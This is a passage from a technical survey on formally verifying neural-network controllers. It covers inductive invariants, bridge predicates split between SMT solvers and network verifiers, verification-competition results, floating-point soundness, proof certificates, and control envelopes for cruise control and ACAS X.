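In the cart example, the four-step search proved that π(x) stays above −0.3125 while x is between 0 and 0.5. It did not prove that x stays in that range, and a disturbance of 0.5 takes the cart from 0.5 to 0.75. One-decision checks also raise false alarms when a system starts from only a few of its states. Suppose the policy must never push the cart outward. Over the whole safe set, the verifier returns SAT with x = 2 as a violation, although no run reaches that state. Over |x| ≤ 1.2, it returns UNSAT.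 Applying this second result to every run requires an inductive invariant showing that the cart stays within 1.2.

### Why halving fails for inductive sets

The same binary search does not work in general when the query includes consecution, because consecution is not monotone in the bound. The bound appears only once in a one-decision query, but the candidate invariant appears on both sides of Inv ∧ Next ⇒ Inv′. Loosening the candidate allows more successor states, but it also adds starting states whose successors must satisfy the invariant too.

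For the candidate |x| ≤ c, the farthest the cart can get in one step is:

| c | Farthest next position | Inductive? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | no |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | yes |
| 1.2 | 1.1 | yes |
| 1.6 | 1.6 | yes |
| 1.8 | 2.3 | no |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | no |

As c grows, the verifier's result changes from SAT to UNSAT and back to SAT. Because there are two tipping points, a SAT result no longer shows whether to raise or lower c.

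With these numbers a binary search might still get lucky. Candidates have to lie between 0.5, to cover the start, and 2, to exclude the bad states, and the first midpoint is 1.25, which is inductive. A stronger disturbance takes the luck away. If w can reach 0.7 in either direction, the farthest next position is 0.5c + 0.7 for c up to 1.5 and 3.5c − 3.8 beyond that. Only values of c from 1.4 to 1.52 are inductive. Now the search goes like this:

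1. c = 1.25 gives SAT, because the cart can reach 1.325. The candidate has to grow.
2. c = 1.625 gives SAT, because the cart can reach about 1.89. The candidate has to shrink.
3. c = 1.4375 gives UNSAT, because the cart gets no farther than about 1.42.

The first two queries both return SAT, but the search must loosen the bound after one and tighten it after the other. Always loosening after SAT would move the bound from 1.25 to 1.625, 1.8125 and on towards 2, while always tightening would move it to 0.875 and on towards 0.5. Neither rule would find a bound that works. The counterexamples don't show which way to move, since in both cases the cart starts at the edge of the candidate and ends outside it, and the verifier cannot determine whether that starting state is reachable.

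To find a single number c, one can try twenty values and see which ones work. But a box around Aurora's thirty inputs has sixty bounds, so trying ten values for each would mean testing 10⁶⁰ combinations.

### A search that does check the inductive step

A year before whiRL 2.0, an overlapping team built a search that includes consecution. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* covers recurrent networks, which process a sequence of inputs and use memory units to carry numbers from one input to the next. Proving a property over a long sequence is difficult for the same reason as proving one about a policy in a loop, and until then the only general method was to unroll the network into one copy per input.

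The tool, RnnVerify, keeps one copy of the network. It turns each memory unit into an ordinary input and adds an input t for the time step. An invariant then bounds the memory inputs at time t. The bounds are linear, with the memory between α_l(t − 1) and α_u(t − 1), and the software has to find the two slopes. It runs two queries on each candidate, one to check that if the bounds hold at time t, they also hold at t + 1, and another to check that they are tight enough to prove the property. The candidate has to pass both.

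The paper's smallest example has one memory unit. At each step the network adds the new input to its memory, replaces a negative total with zero, then outputs the result and stores it. Inputs lie between −3 and 3, and the aim is to prove that the output stays below 16 for five steps. Suppose the memory is at most α(t − 1) at the start of step t. The next value is at most α(t − 1) + 3, which is no more than αt when α is at least 3, so the inductive step holds for those values of α. The output at the fifth step is then at most 4α + 3, which is below 16 when α is less than 3.25, so any α from 3 up to but not including 3.25 proves the property.

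Binary search finds the slope here. It starts with the range −16 to 16 and first tries 0, which fails the inductive step, so the slope has to rise. Then 8 and 4 pass the inductive step but are too loose for the property, 2 fails the inductive step, and 3 passes both. The search succeeds because a failed inductive step means the bound is too tight, while a failed property check means it is too loose. In the cart example, however, the inductive step can fail because the bound is too tight or because it is too loose.

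The simple picture breaks down as soon as two memory units feed each other. In the paper's second example, the first unit's next value is at most the sum of both memories plus 3, and the second's is at most its own memory plus 3. Give the first unit a slope of 8 and the second a slope of 0. The first bound passes, but the second fails, because the second unit can become positive. The smallest slope that works for the second unit is 3. With that change, the first unit can reach 16 + 6 + 3 = 25 at the third step, where its own bound allows only 24. Repairing one bound has broken the other. (The paper raises the second slope to 2, but with that value the first bound still holds for the three steps in question, and the second still fails.)

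In such layers, RnnVerify therefore solves for all the slopes together instead of adjusting them one at a time. It writes the layer's conditions as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A standard solver then either returns slopes that satisfy all the conditions or shows that no linear bounds exist. If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, the tool adds constraints that force tighter ones and solves the program again.

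The team tested RnnVerify on six networks of about 220 neurons that identify a speaker from a voice sample. The property to prove was that changing the sound by at most 0.01 per input would not make the second most likely speaker overtake the first. Testing each network on 25 samples, with sequences of 2 to 20 steps, gave 2,850 queries. RnnVerify proved 1,919 of them, about 67 per cent, with a median time of 5.39 seconds. The others are undecided, because the network may be vulnerable or the template may be too crude. On a smaller network, RnnVerify handled 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling method timed out after 24 hours.

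The success rate depended heavily on the number of memory units. Networks with two units in each recurrent layer passed for all 25 samples at every length. The network with eight units passed for all 25 at two steps, 5 at three steps, and 2 from four steps on. This is partly because the template is a linear bound, which keeps growing with time although the true values usually level off. These networks also have no environment to act on, so the invariant has to describe only the contents of a few memory units.

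### Requirements taken from older algorithms

In both searches, a person still has to specify the property. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024) automates that step. Its tool, SpecTRA, derives requirements for neural networks in areas such as video streaming and congestion control from the older, trusted algorithms for the same tasks. It needs only those algorithms' recorded behaviour, not their source code.

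SpecTRA divides the space of inputs into small cells and keeps those with plenty of observations of every older algorithm. It then looks for cells where there is at least one possible output that none of the algorithms chose. It groups neighbouring cells of this kind and draws the smallest box around each group. The specification is that for any input in the box, the network must choose one of the outputs that the older algorithms chose there. The whole process takes less than 30 seconds.

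For Pensieve, the tool produced 30 specifications from two older streaming algorithms, one based mainly on the viewer's buffer and one that plans several chunks ahead. Under one specification, only the two lowest of the six bitrates are acceptable when the buffer holds 4 to 5 seconds of video and recent chunks arrived slowly. On test recordings, the 30 specifications covered 96 per cent of the states encountered by the buffer-based algorithm and 59 per cent of those encountered by the planning algorithm. Single-step versions of Eliyahu and colleagues' handwritten requirements covered 1 and 7 per cent, respectively.

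The results for the networks show how far testing and proof can diverge. Chaudhary and colleagues checked three sizes of Pensieve. In the recorded test states that fell inside some box, the networks obeyed the specifications 97 to 99 per cent of the time. The verifier α,β-CROWN, asked about every state in the boxes, gave this:

| Network | Proved | Refuted | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve, small | 5 | 20 | 5 |
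| Pensieve, medium | 2 | 22 | 6 |
| Pensieve, large | 1 | 28 | 1 |

Some violations were serious. In one, the large network selected the highest bitrate with only one chunk in the buffer and right after a slow download, where the buffer-based algorithm would choose the lowest. Others may matter less, since a network that is supposed to outperform the older algorithms has to differ from them in some cases, so the team presents its specifications as guidance.

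Aurora fared worse, probably because of the specification. SpecTRA sorted Aurora's outputs into positive, negative and zero, and produced a single requirement that the output must not be zero anywhere in a very large box of inputs. The box includes both ideal conditions and sending ratios of up to 17. Aurora's output varies continuously with its inputs, so if it is never zero in the box, it must have the same sign throughout. A network could therefore satisfy the requirement only by always speeding up or always slowing down there, and any sensible controller has to violate it somewhere. Aurora hardly ever violated it in recorded runs, because an output is almost never exactly zero. The verifier timed out after ten minutes on all three Aurora networks.

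A bound from whiRL 2.0 is true of the policy but may describe behaviour that nobody wants, as with DeepRM. SpecTRA has the opposite problem, because its specifications describe behaviour that somebody wanted but that the policy may not have. Neither tool proposes a set of states and checks that the system stays inside it.

Later work on these systems has mostly focused on covering more inputs. Zangooei and colleagues compare two copies of a policy on related inputs. For Pensieve, one requirement is that if measured throughput rises and nothing else changes, the chosen bitrate should not drop by more than a set number of levels. With six bitrates and no tolerance, this forbids 15 pairs of choices, and their tool, diffRL, sends the verifier one query for each. They say earlier tools, including whiRL, can check only the surroundings of individual points, but this understates the Aurora searches,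 which cover whole ranges of latencies and sending ratios. They also note that a policy that always gives the same output would pass their tests, so the tests are useful only for policies that already perform well. The computer-systems benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes five streaming networks. Its requirements are monotonicity and bounds on prediction error, neither of which involves the effect of one decision on the next.

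## Checking a candidate: dividing the proof between two solvers

Checking consecution requires reasoning about the network and the environment together, because an action matters only through the state it leads to. SMT solvers such as Z3 can handle environments where an action can have several outcomes, and network verifiers can handle networks with thousands of neurons. Zhou and Tripakis found that neither kind of tool could do the whole check, so they divided it between the two.

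### Why one query is too much

For a candidate Inv, a policy f and an environment model Env, the whole check is

(Inv(s) ∧ a = f(s) ∧ Env(s, a, s′)) ⇒ Inv(s′).

Z3 accepts this formula as it stands, but a = f(s) expands into an equation for every neuron, and each ReLU can be either on or off. A general-purpose solver runs out of time checking the combinations.

Network verifiers have trouble with Env instead. Zhou and Tripakis tried writing the environment into the precondition and postcondition, but the verifiers they tried accepted only separate constraints on a network's inputs and outputs, not an equation like x′ = x + 0.1a, which mixes the two. They also tried building the environment into the network as extra layers, but this meant adding the network's input to its output, which those verifiers mostly didn't support. Extra layers also can't represent an environment that allows many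 outputs for one input, because a network computes only one.

This last obstacle is sometimes easy to remove. If the uncertainty is an unknown number in a known range, like the cart's disturbance w, one can make that number an additional input. This is harder when the environment's choices don't reduce to a few numbers.

### The bridge predicate

To divide the check, Zhou and Tripakis introduce a condition on states and actions that they call a bridge predicate. It has to satisfy two implications:

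1. (Inv ∧ a = f(s)) ⇒ Bridge
2. (Bridge ∧ Env) ⇒ Inv′

The first implication involves only the network, and the second involves only the environment. Together they are sound because, for any step from a state in the candidate, the first implies that the state and action are in the bridge, and the second implies that the next state is also in the candidate.

The method is also complete, in the sense that every inductive candidate has a bridge. The proof uses Inv ∧ a = f(s) as the bridge, which always works but turns the second implication into the original problem, so the theorem is little help in practice. A useful bridge must be much simpler than the network but still precise enough for the second implication to hold.

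The simplest approach is to describe only the network's actions, but this can fail. Zhou and Tripakis show this with a counter that should run through 0, 1, 2, 3 and then return to 0. The network outputs −1 to count up and 1 to reset. The strongest statement about its actions alone is that they are −1 or 1. This allows −1 at 3, which would take the counter to 4, although the network never outputs −1 there. On the cart, with the candidate |x| ≤ 1.2, the strongest statement about actions alone is |a| ≤ 0.6. This allows a = 0.6 at x = 1.2, where the policy actually outputs −0.6, and a disturbance of 0.5 would then put the cart at 2.3.

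The bridge therefore has to record which actions go with which states. Zhou and Tripakis build it from pieces:

Bridge = (p₁ ∧ ψ₁) ∨ (p₂ ∧ ψ₂) ∨ … ∨ (pₙ ∧ ψₙ).

Each pᵢ is a region of states, and together the regions cover the candidate exactly. Each ψᵢ is a range of actions that contains every output of the network on pᵢ. The first implication holds automatically, since any state in the candidate lies in some pᵢ and the network's output there lies in ψᵢ. The second splits into n separate checks, one per region. Zhou and Tripakis point out in their slides that these checks can run in parallel.

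### Bound, check, then accept, refute or split

The regions come from an algorithm that starts with the whole candidate as one box and cuts it up only where necessary:

1. Take a box p from the queue, and have the network verifier compute a range ψ that contains all the network's outputs on p.
2. Have the SMT solver check whether every state in p, combined with every action in ψ, leads back into the candidate. If so, accept p and add p ∧ ψ to the bridge.
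3. Otherwise, have it check whether every such combination leads out of the candidate. If so, stop, because the candidate is not inductive.
4. If neither holds, split p into smaller boxes and put them in the queue.

When the queue is empty, the candidate is inductive, and the algorithm returns both the verdict and the bridge. In the implementation, Z3 checks the environment, and AutoLiRPA, the engine inside α,β-CROWN, computes the ranges.

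On the cart with |x| ≤ 1.2, the first box runs from −1.2 to 1.2 and fails, so the algorithm cuts it at 0. The two halves mirror each other. The right half goes like this:

| Positions x | Range of actions | Farthest next position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.2 | −0.6 to 0 | 1.7 | split |
| 0 to 0.6 | −0.3 to 0 | 1.1 | accept |
| 0.6 to 1.2 | −0.6 to −0.3 | 1.4 | split |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | −0.45 to −0.3 | 1.1 | accept |
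| 0.9 to 1.2 | −0.6 to −0.45 | 1.25 | split |
| 0.9 to 1.05 | −0.525 to −0.45 | 1.1 | accept |
| 1.05 to 1.2 | −0.6 to −0.525 | 1.175 | accept |

The third column pairs the rightmost position in the interval with the weakest push to the left, even though the policy never combines them. Smaller intervals reduce this error. Four intervals are enough on each side, so the bridge has eight pieces.

The set |x| ≤ 1 is also inductive, but the algorithm never finishes on this candidate. In the interval of width d that touches 1, the rightmost position is 1 and the weakest push to the left is −0.5(1 − d). With w = 0.5, the farthest next position is therefore computed as 1 + d/2, which is outside the set. Halving the interval halves the overshoot but never removes it. A bridge does exist, as the completeness theorem guarantees. It is |x| ≤ 1 together with a = −0.5x, a sloping line that no finite collection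 of boxes fits tightly enough.

The method needs a candidate with some margin. For |x| ≤ c, with c between 1 and 1.5, the interval at the edge passes once its width is at most c − 1. At c = 1.01 this takes 16 intervals, only twice as many as at c = 1.2. A person who proposes a slightly looser candidate therefore loses little precision and may prevent the software from running forever.

Refutation has a similar gap, because the third step succeeds only if every combination of state, action and disturbance leaves the candidate, even though a single bad outcome is enough to break consecution. Without a disturbance, the step refutes the cart's false candidate |x| ≤ 2. Five halvings lead to the interval from 1.875 to 2, where the smallest next position is 2.0625. With the disturbance, the step never succeeds, because the cart can move from x = 2 to any position from 2 to 3, and 2 is still inside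 the candidate. No interval has only bad outcomes, so the algorithm keeps splitting.

A small addition would probably fix this. When the second step fails, the SMT solver has found a state from which the system seems able to leave the candidate invariant. One could run the network on that state to get its true action, then check whether that action can lead to a bad outcome in the environment. At x = 2, this would find the step to 3 described earlier.

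### The maze experiments

Zhou and Tripakis tested the method on what they call a 2D maze, although the safe region is an open rectangle. An object has position (x, y), and the network chooses a movement (a, b). The next position is x′ = x + 0.1a and y′ = y + 0.1b. In a second version, the environment multiplies both movements by an unknown factor between 0.5 and 1. The relevant regions are:

- start: x from 0.3 to 0.4, y from 0.6 to 0.7
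- goal: both coordinates from 0.8 to 0.9
- safe region: x from 0.22 to 0.98, y from 0.54 to 0.98
- candidate: x from 0.25 to 0.95, y from 0.55 to 0.95

They wrote the candidate by hand and used it for every network. For each version they trained nine networks with two layers, from 32 to 1,024 neurons per layer. They compared the divided check with Z3 on the single formula, with a limit of one hour. These are the times in seconds for seven of the nine sizes:

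| Neurons per layer | Z3 alone, fixed movement | Z3 alone, uncertain movement | Divided, fixed | Divided, uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 52 | 40 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| 48 | 410 | 3,002 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| 56 | 1,204 | timeout | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 64 | timeout | timeout | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| 128 | timeout | timeout | 2.21 (refuted) | 1.43 |
| 512 | timeout | timeout | 3.04 | 2.30 |
| 1,024 | timeout | timeout | 1.94 | 5.23 |

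The divided check settled each of the 18 cases in about 0.4 to 5 seconds. It proved the candidate inductive in 17 of them, using 25 to 307 boxes. The time seems to depend more on how sharply the learned function bends near the edge of the candidate than on the size of the network. With fixed movement, the network with 1,024 neurons per layer needed 38 splits, fewer than the 60 needed by the one with 512.

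In the remaining case, with 128 neurons per layer and fixed movement, the algorithm refuted the candidate. The policy may still be safe. Zhou and Tripakis also ran NNV and JuliaReach, two tools that over-approximate the reachable states step by step, and both proved the same network safe for 50 steps. A different candidate might have worked, but the person would have had to find it. The paper's appendix states that the divided method verified safety in every scenario, which overlooks this case.

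The step-by-step tools also failed on some networks because their over-approximations were too loose. NNV could not prove 50 steps safe for the networks with 40 and 512 neurons per layer, and JuliaReach could not do so for the networks with 512 and 1,024. The divided check proved all of these networks safe for runs of any length.

These are strong results on an easy problem with only two state variables. Each split produces four boxes, and that number doubles with every variable added. Zhou and Tripakis also leave the automatic discovery of candidates to future work. In the version with uncertain movement, all nine candidates were inductive, so the experiments never tested refutation in the setting where the cart shows it can fail. The baseline was also weak, since Z3 was expected to struggle with the networks. A fairer baseline today would be a network verifier working on the policy and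 environment combined.

### Exact search and bound propagation

The divided method needs the network verifier's ranges to be correct, but they don't have to be exact. Network verifiers work in two main ways, and what a result proves depends on which one was used.

An exact verifier searches for a violating input by cases. Once it fixes a ReLU as on or off, that neuron is linear, and fixing enough of them leaves a problem that a linear-programming solver can decide. Marabou, the verifier behind whiRL 2.0, works this way. Suppose we want to find the policy's strongest push to the left for |x| ≤ 2. With the cart's single neuron off, the policy is −0.5x on positions up to 1.5. With the neuron on, it is 2.5x − 4.5 on positions from 1.5 upwards. The minimum in both cases is −0.75, so that is the exact answer. Marzari and colleagues note that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, so no known method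 avoids the exponential worst case.

Bound propagation avoids the cases by replacing each undecided ReLU with straight lines that lie above and below it. Below ReLU(z) one can use the line αz for any α from 0 to 1. On the cart this gives

π(x) ≥ −0.5x + 3α(x − 1.5).

With α = 0, the lowest value on the right is −1, at x = 2. With α = 1, it is −9.5, at x = −2. With α = 1/6, the x terms cancel and the bound is −0.75 everywhere, which is the exact answer. The α in α,β-CROWN refers to an automatic search for good slopes like this one. With many neurons, even the best slopes usually give a bound below the exact answer.

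Modern verifiers use branch and bound, which splits the input region or fixes some neurons as active or inactive until the bounds are tight enough. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to its method for including the fixed neurons in the bounds. According to Marzari and colleagues, tools of this kind are complete only if the branching is exhaustive or an exact solver resolves the remaining cases.

Bounds that lie entirely in the permitted region prove the consecution step, as UNSAT from an exact search does. If the bounds lie entirely in the forbidden region, every state in the box breaks consecution. Zhou and Tripakis's third step uses this as its refutation test. The result is inconclusive if the bounds overlap both regions.

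The results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* show the difference that branching makes. SuperSimple, an entrant that looks for counterexamples and then propagates bounds without branching, returned UNSAT on 544 problems in the main track. α,β-CROWN, which uses related bounds and adds branching, returned UNSAT on 1,982.

The choice of which quantity to bound also matters. Zhou and Tripakis bound the action on its own. A verifier that carries linear bounds through the policy and the environment together obtains x + π(x) = 0.5x wherever the neuron is off. On |x| ≤ 1 this is at most 0.5 in magnitude, and adding the disturbance gives a bound of exactly 1. This verifier therefore needs only one query for the candidate, while the box method would run forever on it.

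### Closed-loop queries in current tools

Zhou and Tripakis could not handle that kind of combined query, but it is now fairly routine. α,β-CROWN won the competition in both 2025 and 2026, solving 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the 2026 main track. It runs on graphics processors and supports residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and nonlinear functions such as sine and cosine.

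*The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes Marabou as a complete verifier that runs on ordinary processors and lets users state arbitrary linear properties. Marabou does not appear in the 2025 or 2026 results, but researchers still build on it, mainly because it can produce proofs that other programs can check.

The competition now includes some one-step checks on closed loops. Its cersyve benchmark combines the policy, the dynamics and a learned certificate in a single network, with two to six state variables, and the verifier has to show that no step leaves the certified set. Another benchmark concerns the stability of a simulated quadrotor drone and uses a small ReLU network to approximate its dynamics. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes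 an addition to α,β-CROWN that discards parts of a region as soon as bounds rule them out, which can cut the running time on stability problems by more than half.

The first version of the standard query language was also an obstacle, because its queries could not relate inputs to outputs by arithmetic. In one aircraft-taxiing benchmark, the network needed an extra connection that copied its inputs to its outputs so that a query could compare the two. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a new version that allows arithmetic over any inputs and outputs. A query can now state directly that x + 0.1a exceeds 0.95, so the maze's environment no longer has to become part of the network. A query can also declare several copies of one network and mark them as equal, which lets a verifier reuse bounds across copies. This should help k-induction, where the copies add the most computation.

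Solvers do not yet fully support the language. In 2026 they handled most queries in the new format and used the old one for queries with unsupported constructs. Four benchmarks existed only in the new format, all in an additional track where only six tools scored. α,β-CROWN had the top score on every benchmark in that track.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) presents CLIPPER, a more specialised tool that applies branch and bound to nonlinear systems with a network in the loop. On problems from ARCH-COMP 2025, a competition for verifying control systems, it solves more cases than the best earlier method for discrete time steps.

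For a ReLU policy with simple arithmetic dynamics, one combined query is probably now a better first attempt than dividing the proof. Dividing it still makes sense when the environment contains logic that an SMT solver handles well and a network handles badly, such as counters, modes and protocol rules.

### When the checker is wrong

A proof by invariant relies on the verifier's UNSAT results, and verifiers are large programs with bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such result, nnenum had 58, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, had 94. Agate, a newcomer, had 955, partly because of a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The totals include errors that only waste time, such as invalid counterexamples, as well as false UNSAT results, which can certify an unsafe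 policy.

The true number of false UNSAT results may be higher, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and count an UNSAT as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. Two of the benchmarks address this. In one, the designers planted counterexamples that standard searches have difficulty finding. The other translates logic puzzles with known answers into networks.

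Vibecheck came second, within 3 per cent of α,β-CROWN's score and with no wrong answers on record. Its developers had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, write it over two months. If people can produce a fast verifier this easily, there will be many more of them, and a good competition record is a weak reason to trust code that hardly anyone has read.

Even if a verifier has no bugs, its proof may not hold for the network as it actually runs. Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but a computer runs it in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. Zhou and Tripakis converted their networks to another file format and found that the outputs of the two versions differed by up to about 10⁻⁶ over a million random inputs per network. They could not determine why.

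A difference of that size is harmless if the invariant has a margin. Starting from |x| ≤ 1.2, the cart gets no farther than 1.1, which leaves 0.1 for rounding. But it can reach exactly 1 from |x| ≤ 1, so the slightest outward error takes it outside the set. The proof would then no longer apply, even though the cart would still be far from danger. One remedy is to enlarge the modeled disturbance slightly so that it also covers rounding.

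Such a margin protects against accidents but perhaps not sabotage. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that an attacker can design a network whose behaviour depends on the hardware and software that run it, and that verifying the real-valued function will miss this. More precise arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help unless the deployed network uses it too. The risk is greatest for policies obtained from someone else.

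Researchers have started to make the gap explicit. Roy and colleagues' language has a type, "real", that lets users allow the solver to ignore rounding in a query. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, accounts for rounding in its bounds when it runs on an ordinary processor. The competition has also tightened its rules for counterexamples. Earlier editions let a counterexample miss the constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 the input has to satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output satisfies its constraints only to within 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't count the result against tools that answered UNSAT.

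### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a SAT result by replaying it, but for UNSAT the verifier has to produce a proof certificate that a separate program checks. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) explains that this is more realistic than verifying the verifier itself, because a mature verifier is too complex to prove correct, while the checker can be small.

Marabou's certificates follow the structure of its search. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes them as trees in which each branching point records a case split and each leaf contains weights for the linear constraints that hold there. By the Farkas lemma, a system of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some weighted sum of them is an obvious contradiction. The checker computes the weighted sum at each leaf and checks whether it is such a contradiction.

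The cart's certificate is short enough to write out. The claim is that no x ≤ 1.2 makes x + π(x) greater than 0.7. There are two leaves:

- Neuron off: x + π(x) equals 0.5x. Half of the constraint x ≤ 1.2 is 0.5x ≤ 0.6, and adding the requirement 0.5x > 0.7 gives 0.7 < 0.6.
- Neuron on: this requires x ≥ 1.5. Adding x ≤ 1.2 gives 1.5 ≤ 1.2.

Certificates can also include lemmas, which make some branches unnecessary. *PICID* (2025) describes lemmas that derive one bound from another. Here x ≤ 1.2 means that the neuron's input is at most −0.3, so its output is 0. With this lemma, the proof no longer needs the second leaf or the branching.

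Large networks produce much larger trees. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that proof size depends on the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could affect it as well. Researchers have since written a separate checker in Imandra, which also let them prove the checker sound.

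The competition's organisers name mandatory UNSAT proofs as a long-term goal. For a policy in a loop, a certificate from the network verifier would cover only part of the argument. With the divided method, someone also has to check Z3's answers about the environment and confirm that the boxes cover the whole candidate. The bridge makes this easier because it lists every box with its range of actions, and a second pair of solvers can check the list independently.

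## Invariants written by people, with the network checked against them

Zhou and Tripakis's software computes its bridge predicate from a trained network, but a person can also write the bridge before any network exists. The person writes a rule, called a control envelope, that specifies which actions are acceptable in each state, and proves that every controller that follows it is safe. The software then only has to check that the trained network stays inside the envelope.

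Suppose an engineer wants the cart to stay within |x| ≤ 1.2. The disturbance can move the cart by up to 0.5 in either direction, so the envelope permits action a at position x when |x + a| ≤ 0.7. At x = 1, it permits any action from −1.7 to −0.3, which includes the policy's choice of −0.5. Checking the policy against this envelope gives the same query as before, and the answer is UNSAT. The envelope adds nothing for one small cart, but it is useful when the physics is hard to analyse or when engineers keep retraining the network.

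### A stopping distance as the invariant

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer develop the method for systems that move continuously between decisions. Their running example is adaptive cruise control, where a car follows another that drives at constant speed, and the gap p between them must stay above zero. The gap changes at rate v, which is negative when the cars are getting closer, and v changes at rate a, which is positive when the rear car brakes. (The paper's differential equation uses the opposite sign for a, but its conditions use this one.) The hardest possible braking is B, and the controller makes a new decision at least every T seconds.

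The envelope always permits full braking. It permits any other a only if the car could still brake in time at the next decision:

2B(p + Tv + T²a/2) > (v + Ta)².

The bracket on the left is the gap after T seconds, and v + Ta is the speed at that time. Full braking cancels a closing speed s over a distance of s²/2B, so the remaining gap must exceed that distance. A further clause rules out a gap that closes and reopens between two decisions.

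The loop invariant applies the same idea to the present moment: 2Bp > v². The network query uses T = 0.1 and B = 100. If the gap is 5 and closing at 25, the car needs 3.125 to stop closing, so the state is inside the invariant. Coasting for 0.1 seconds would shrink the gap to 2.5, less than the 3.125 it still needs. The envelope therefore rules out coasting and requires a to be at least about 21.6.

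### The proof in KeYmaera X

Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for programs that mix a computer's decisions with differential equations, and KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for it. The claim to prove has the form

init → [(ctrl; plant)*] p > 0.

The star means any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". So the formula means that if the system starts in an initial state and alternates between control decisions and physical motion for any length of time, the gap stays positive.

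In *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022), Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues explain that the user supplies the loop invariant and KeYmaera X splits the claim into three goals: initiation, consecution and safety. Consecution has one case for each option in the envelope. Under full braking, the quantity 2Bp − v² changes at the rate 2Bv − 2va = 2v(B − a), which is zero when a = B, so if the quantity starts above zero, it stays there. For the other options, the proof uses the envelope's own condition. A decision procedure handles the remaining polynomial arithmetic.

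The paper gives this hand-written invariant as 2Bp ≥ v², together with p > 0. If 2Bp = v² while the cars are closing, full braking brings the gap to exactly zero, which violates the safety property. The strict inequality 2Bp > v² avoids this.

### From the envelope to a network query

The proof so far involves no network. To connect the two, Teuber and colleagues use ModelPlex, a method that derives checks from a verified model. It turns the envelope into a formula about the current state and the chosen action. The query for the network is then:

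- precondition: the state satisfies the loop invariant
- negated postcondition: the envelope forbids the network's action

If the result is UNSAT, the envelope's guarantee holds for the network for unlimited time. From any state inside the invariant, the network picks a permitted action, and the KeYmaera X proof shows that every permitted action leads back inside. In the logic, the network is written as a program that picks an arbitrary number and discards every run in which that number differs from the network's output. The theorem covers networks with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh functions, but the tool, N³V, handles only ReLU. After retraining, only the network query has to run again.

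### Squares and products in the query

The cruise-control conditions contain squares, which standard network verifiers don't accept. The team's algorithm, Mosaic, gets round this in four steps:

1. It encloses each curved condition between piecewise linear bounds.
2. It cuts the input space into regions and writes one linear query for each.
3. A network verifier, nnenum, lists every part of a region where a violation may exist.
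4. In each such part all the ReLUs are fixed as on or off, so the network reduces to a linear formula. The SMT solver Z3 combines that formula with the original curved condition and throws out the false alarms.

The fourth step makes the method complete, and it takes little compute because Z3 only handles the network's inputs, and cruise control has just two. The second step makes the method faster. One collision-avoidance specification could expand into as many as 39 trillion combinations of conditions, which Mosaic reduced to about 19,000 queries.

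General-purpose solvers did not solve the same cruise-control problems. Z3 returned "unknown", and three others were still running after 12 hours. Teuber and colleagues also tried four tools that compute reachable states step by step, on 0.009 per cent of the states. Only one proved anything, taking 711 seconds to show that the system stays safe for a tenth of a second.

### What the checks found

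For cruise control, the team trained one network with two layers of 64 neurons and another with four layers. The checks took between 47 and 300 seconds, depending on the network and the approximation. The larger network chose a forbidden action for about 3 per cent of its inputs. Simulations from those regions of the input space produced a crash, in which the network made the wrong decision at a gap of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25.

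The team then retrained the network, starting about 13 per cent of the training runs in the regions N³V had listed. After two rounds, violations remained only at gaps below 0.08, where an emergency-braking controller can take over. N³V proved in 70 to 277 seconds that there were none elsewhere.

The largest case study is a neural version of ACAS X, a system that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft. There is one network for each previous advisory, with six layers of 45 neurons. The envelope and invariant came from earlier work on ACAS X. These are the results when the other aircraft is in level flight:

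| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Regions with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | none |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | none |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |
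| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |

In one violation, the network advises a climb and then reverses to a strong descent, which leads to a near collision six seconds later. The two "safe" results are also limited. They leave out the advisory "clear of conflict", and a non-exhaustive search found violations in both networks when the other aircraft was climbing or descending. Because each advisory determines which network acts next, showing that two of the eight networks are safe would not show that the whole system is safe.

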